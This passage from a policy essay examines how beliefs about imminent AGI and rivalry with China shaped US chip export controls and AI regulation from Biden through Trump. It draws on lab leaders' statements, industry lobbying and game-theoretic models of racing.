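It is harder to tell how much beliefs about AGI shaped the policy. Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford, and according to Transformer, the controls arose partly from fear that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Estevez gives a simpler military reason. He expects AI to run autonomous weapons, logistics and command, and says American forces should never enter a fair fight.

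Both motives lead to chip controls if more computing power reliably improves AI. Amodei and his colleagues had helped establish that relationship while at OpenAI. A lab's research could therefore shape the controls even if no lab leader asked for them.

The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Huawei. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology, to stop TSMC from supplying the company. Biden's officials extended this approach to China's whole advanced chip industry. They had approved the plan by early 2022 and wanted to act before Chinese companies could get Nvidia's H100. China's military exercises around Taiwan that August made the matter more urgent.

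Biden's officials restricted chip exports against the wishes of several American companies, including Nvidia, the industry's leading chip designer. This suggests that the policy did not simply serve the technology industry. Nvidia modified its chips to meet the rules and sold them as the A800 and H800, but the government banned those in October 2023. The Commerce Department had wanted to allow a chip roughly as good as the A800, but the White House and three other departments refused.

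### The argument from short timelines

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, senior officials paid more attention to AGI. According to Transformer, many people in Washington came to think that AGI could arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to get it would keep a decisive advantage. In early 2025, Axios journalists wrote that Biden's top officials had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

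In October 2024, Amodei had offered a strategy based on similar assumptions. He called it an "entente" and credited the idea to a draft from RAND, which Matheny had led since 2022. A coalition of democracies would build AI quickly while limiting its rivals' access to chips. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they gave up competing, and confront them with a superior military if they did not. The idea came from RAND, so in this case a researcher influenced a lab leader rather than the reverse.

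In January 2025, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* explicitly linked AI timelines to policy. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China had them too, he expected both countries to make extremely rapid scientific progress, and thought China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China did not have them, he expected America and its allies to lead at least for a time, and thought they might keep that lead by using AI to build better AI.

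He did not think DeepSeek's success had disproved this. The company reportedly had 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion. At the same price, a million chips would cost $20 billion, and he thought purchases that large would be hard to hide. Smuggling might therefore supply one good lab without giving China enough chips for the contest he expected.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls this strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests. He argues that nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so the country that built it first could lose along with everyone else. Chip controls would do nothing to solve that problem, though Amodei would answer that a lead gives careful companies more time to work on it.

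Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI. He argued that the free world's survival depended on a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He then founded a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and that reportedly managed over $1.5 billion by 2026. The fund gave him a financial stake in the build-out he recommended, though he may simply have invested according to his beliefs.

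Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years and that the essay brought the idea into the mainstream. The timing is consistent with the essay having influenced the commission, but doesn't prove that it did.

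Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, was a more direct link to industry. He advised the head of Palantir, a defence software company, but Palantir is not a frontier lab. Congress did not create the programme. Trump later compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to apply AI to science.

### How Trump's officials changed the meaning of winning

In a 25-minute call days before the January 2025 inauguration, Altman told Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during his term, The Japan Times (2025) reports, citing three people familiar with the call. Altman also presented a $100 billion data centre deal as a way to do so before Chinese competitors. Trump then announced the project, Stargate, at the White House.

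This is the clearest record of a lab leader presenting a belief about AGI to a president. It doesn't show that Trump adopted the belief, since Stargate also gave him a very large private investment to announce, which any president might want.

OpenAI used the China argument much more widely in its 2025 submission for the AI Action Plan. In a passage quoted by Abiri, it warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, at least one in support of every proposal. The proposals included faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Google and Anthropic also presented AI policy as an international contest.

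The administration agreed with OpenAI on construction and government use, but many of its officials had wanted both anyway. The copyright request is a better test of OpenAI's influence because it was more specific to AI companies. The plan omitted the request, although Trump spoke in favour of the companies' position when he launched it.

Trump's advisers accepted the idea of a race but often rejected the belief that AGI was imminent, which had made the race urgent under Biden. Sriram Krishnan called that belief "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning meant getting the world to use American technology. RealClearWorld's *The Real AI Race* (2025) notes that Sacks cited the need to win when he justified selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

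In May 2025 Sacks wrote that Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which limited chip sales to many countries, had to be withdrawn for America to win the race. Five days later the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. As an adviser, Sacks had real influence on AI policy, but Nvidia had also opposed the rule from the start.

The evidence is stronger that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, influenced Trump. The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. That summer, after Huang appealed directly to Trump, it reversed the decision in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales. Trump defended the reversal by calling the H20 "an old chip" and "obsolete". Two analysts told The Wire China that this language sounded distinctly like Nvidia's private talking points.

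Trump also had his own reason to relax the controls, which he used as leverage in trade talks. That summer his administration lifted restrictions on chip-design software after China agreed to resume some sales of rare earths. Few specialists were left to object, because the administration had closed the White House directorate that helped design Biden's controls, and the bureau in charge of them had lost at least 30% of the staff working on export policy and licences.

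Amodei said in January 2025 that the government should ban the H20. A year later he said that letting Nvidia sell China the much better H200 was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The administration allowed sales of both chips, two of the largest exceptions to export controls, even though Amodei had made perhaps the most detailed case for controls of any lab leader.

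### Why the industry disagrees about chip sales

| Who | View of transformative AI | Position on chips for China | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | It will probably arrive within a few years | Tighten the controls | Chinese labs compete with Anthropic |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | People will have superintelligence in the next few years | Slow geopolitical rivals, though Meta's trade group resists stronger controls | Meta buys chips and competes with Chinese apps |
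| Huang, Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology | Sell more | Nvidia sells the chips |
| Sacks, formerly at the White House | Winning depends on worldwide adoption | Sell China some chips | He has invested in technology companies |

Whether export controls on chips make sense depends partly on when AGI arrives, because the controls stop working once China can make equally good chips. Suppose they hold China back for six years, and that Chinese chip makers then catch up because they have had their home market to themselves. Two people who both want America to stay ahead could still disagree about the controls. One who puts the chance of AGI within six years at 80% will expect the controls to be working when it arrives, while one who puts it at 10% will expect America to lose a large market and still face an equal rival when AGI comes.

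Sacks and Nvidia also argue that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to build its own. According to Brussels Report, Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly explained export controls have also led other countries to favour local suppliers over American ones.

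Estevez thinks this dependence would be temporary. In his view, China's established method is to learn a foreign technology, undercut its makers and take over the market. He also says a Chinese model running on American chips is still a Chinese product. Khan objects to weakened versions of new chips because Chinese companies could buy enough of them to make up for the lower performance.

Commercial interests alone would lead to much the same division. China accounted for 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022 and 13% in 2024, so Huang had good reason to oppose the controls whatever he thought about AGI. Anthropic sells no chips and gains if its Chinese competitors can't get them. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition.

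Zuckerberg is a partial exception. He expects superintelligence soon, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as favouring actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". But Meta belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, which has opposed stronger controls. The council also represents Amazon and Microsoft, so its position may not reflect Zuckerberg's own views.

The views of officials with no financial stake in chip sales are more informative, and they disagreed too. Khan and Estevez favoured strict controls. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, enforced the controls and pressed allies to match them, but called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, dismissed the military justification as "a nice lie" because he thought that China's army would get the AI it needed anyway and that the real contest was economic.

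### China as an argument against regulation

Someone who believes AI will soon be very powerful may for that reason want both strict chip controls and strict safety rules at home. But opponents of regulation have cited the race with China as a reason for fewer rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyzes Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, describes a common belief that American companies were promoting the country's values and interests by building AI. In those hearings, Altman used the interests of small businesses to connect American values with unrestricted development.

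The China argument was prominent in the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. His explanation isn't evidence that the warning about China persuaded him.

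Lab leaders who believe transformative AI is near disagreed about SB 1047, so that belief doesn't determine a company's view of regulation. OpenAI opposed the bill, Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after it was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Officials sometimes cited competition with China to defend decisions they had already made. Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting requirements. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, and he did so on the day DeepSeek released R1. The release can't explain his decision, though it may have made it easier to defend.

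Companies and investors also spent money promoting the argument. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. That August, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and to oppose policies that might help China gain superiority. But according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterm elections, while groups favouring safety did well.

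The China argument was reportedly also one reason Trump postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes a conflict in Washington over the next two months between the fear of losing control of AI and the fear of losing to China. The first fear leads people to favor slower development and collective action, while the second leads them to favor speed and see safety rules as obstacles. Many of the main participants want to believe both narratives.

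Anthropic tries to reconcile them by arguing that a large American lead would allow time for caution, whereas in a close race companies would release models too quickly and governments would hesitate to regulate. The company thinks that tighter controls, together with action against Chinese labs that copy the abilities of American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of that time for precautions, rather than using all of it to extend the lead.

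### Reasons to take the advocates seriously

Many advocates of the race narrative believe it, and some have given up money because of it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A firm that cared only about sales would have had little reason to make this decision, although it may have won Anthropic some goodwill in Washington.

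American officials also had reasons to fear China that did not come from the labs. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, finds that state actors and policy commentators largely drive the story of an AI cold war, because they see the military and ideological uses of AI as vital. Biden needed little persuasion from lab leaders to compete with China. His instruction on economic and technological competition was to "go for the jugular", according to four people familiar with his orders.

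Chinese progress is real too. Altman has said that Chinese companies are near the frontier in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’*. He benefits from saying so, but Anthropic similarly says that the best American models are "at least several months" ahead. A government could reasonably worry about a rival that close even if the rival's leaders had no plan to build AGI first.

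These points rebut the charge that companies invented the rivalry, but they don't show that China is racing to build AGI, which Altman claimed in 2017 and which the call for an American Manhattan Project took for granted. Officials who correctly see China as a formidable competitor could still be mistaken about what it is trying to build.

### Could the race narrative make itself true?

Chinese leaders hear what American leaders say about a race and see the controls that follow. In the stag hunt described earlier, racing is always worth 2, while holding back is worth 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races. If the rival races with probability q, holding back is worth 3 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than 2 when q is more than one third. On these payoffs, Beijing could have reason to race even if it thought Washington probably wasn't racing.

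American statements and controls could plausibly raise Beijing's estimate of q. The AI Action Plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. When the plan came out, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said this opening made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. A few months earlier, Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Restricting experts' travel is one sign that a government has begun to treat a technology as a security matter.

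China's reaction is clearest in chips. Beijing strengthened its drive for self-sufficiency after the first Trump administration sanctioned the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. It has also responded to American controls by restricting critical minerals. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China might look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

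Export controls may also have made Chinese labs more efficient. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s and argues that Chinese developers adapted by building models that need less computing power. Amodei argues that the controls were not the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, since every lab regularly finds ways to train models more cheaply.

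There is also good evidence that Beijing would have built its own chip industry anyway. CSIS notes that China already had a plan to replace foreign chips two years before Trump first took office. Estevez says that nothing Washington did would have changed that. He attributes China's limits on rare earths to American tariffs, and argues that Beijing would have retaliated in 2022 if the chip controls had been the reason.

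Events after Washington relaxed its rules support Estevez's view. After the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again in 2025, Chinese authorities summoned the company over suspected security risks in its chips. UTS (2025) expected a harder push towards self-sufficiency to follow. If American restrictions were the main reason for that push, loosening them should have weakened it. But Chinese leaders had already seen Washington impose and lift restrictions, and may no longer have trusted American supplies.

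All this evidence is about chips, trade and security, not AGI. The United States has probably helped intensify the contest over chips, but there is no comparable evidence that it has caused a Chinese race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that such a race has begun and urge the US government to avoid provoking one.

Anthropic's argument for a large lead leaves out this possible reaction. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two teams that don't know their capabilities each choose a safety level of µ/(2e), where µ is the range of possible capabilities and e is their enmity. If µ and e are both 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Doubling the range to 1 raises the safety level to 1, which means full precautions, because small shortcuts are then less likely to decide the race. But if chip controls also double the enmity, the safety level returns to 0.5. The model treats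 capability as random instead of something one country can limit in another, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of controls.

According to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported in spring 2026 that the US and Chinese governments were considering official AI talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Serious talks would show that the race narrative has not made cooperation impossible. But around the same time, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Six months later, the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres.

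Anthropic supports safety discussions with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best if America has a large lead. Chinese officials may be reluctant to accept limits that would keep China behind. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's attempts to slow Chinese labs undermine progress towards shared safety rules. Talks about accidents or criminal misuse could succeed without settling that dispute, because both governments would benefit whichever was ahead. But for each side to think the other less likely to be racing, the two governments would have to agree on a way to check, such as inspections of the largest data centres.
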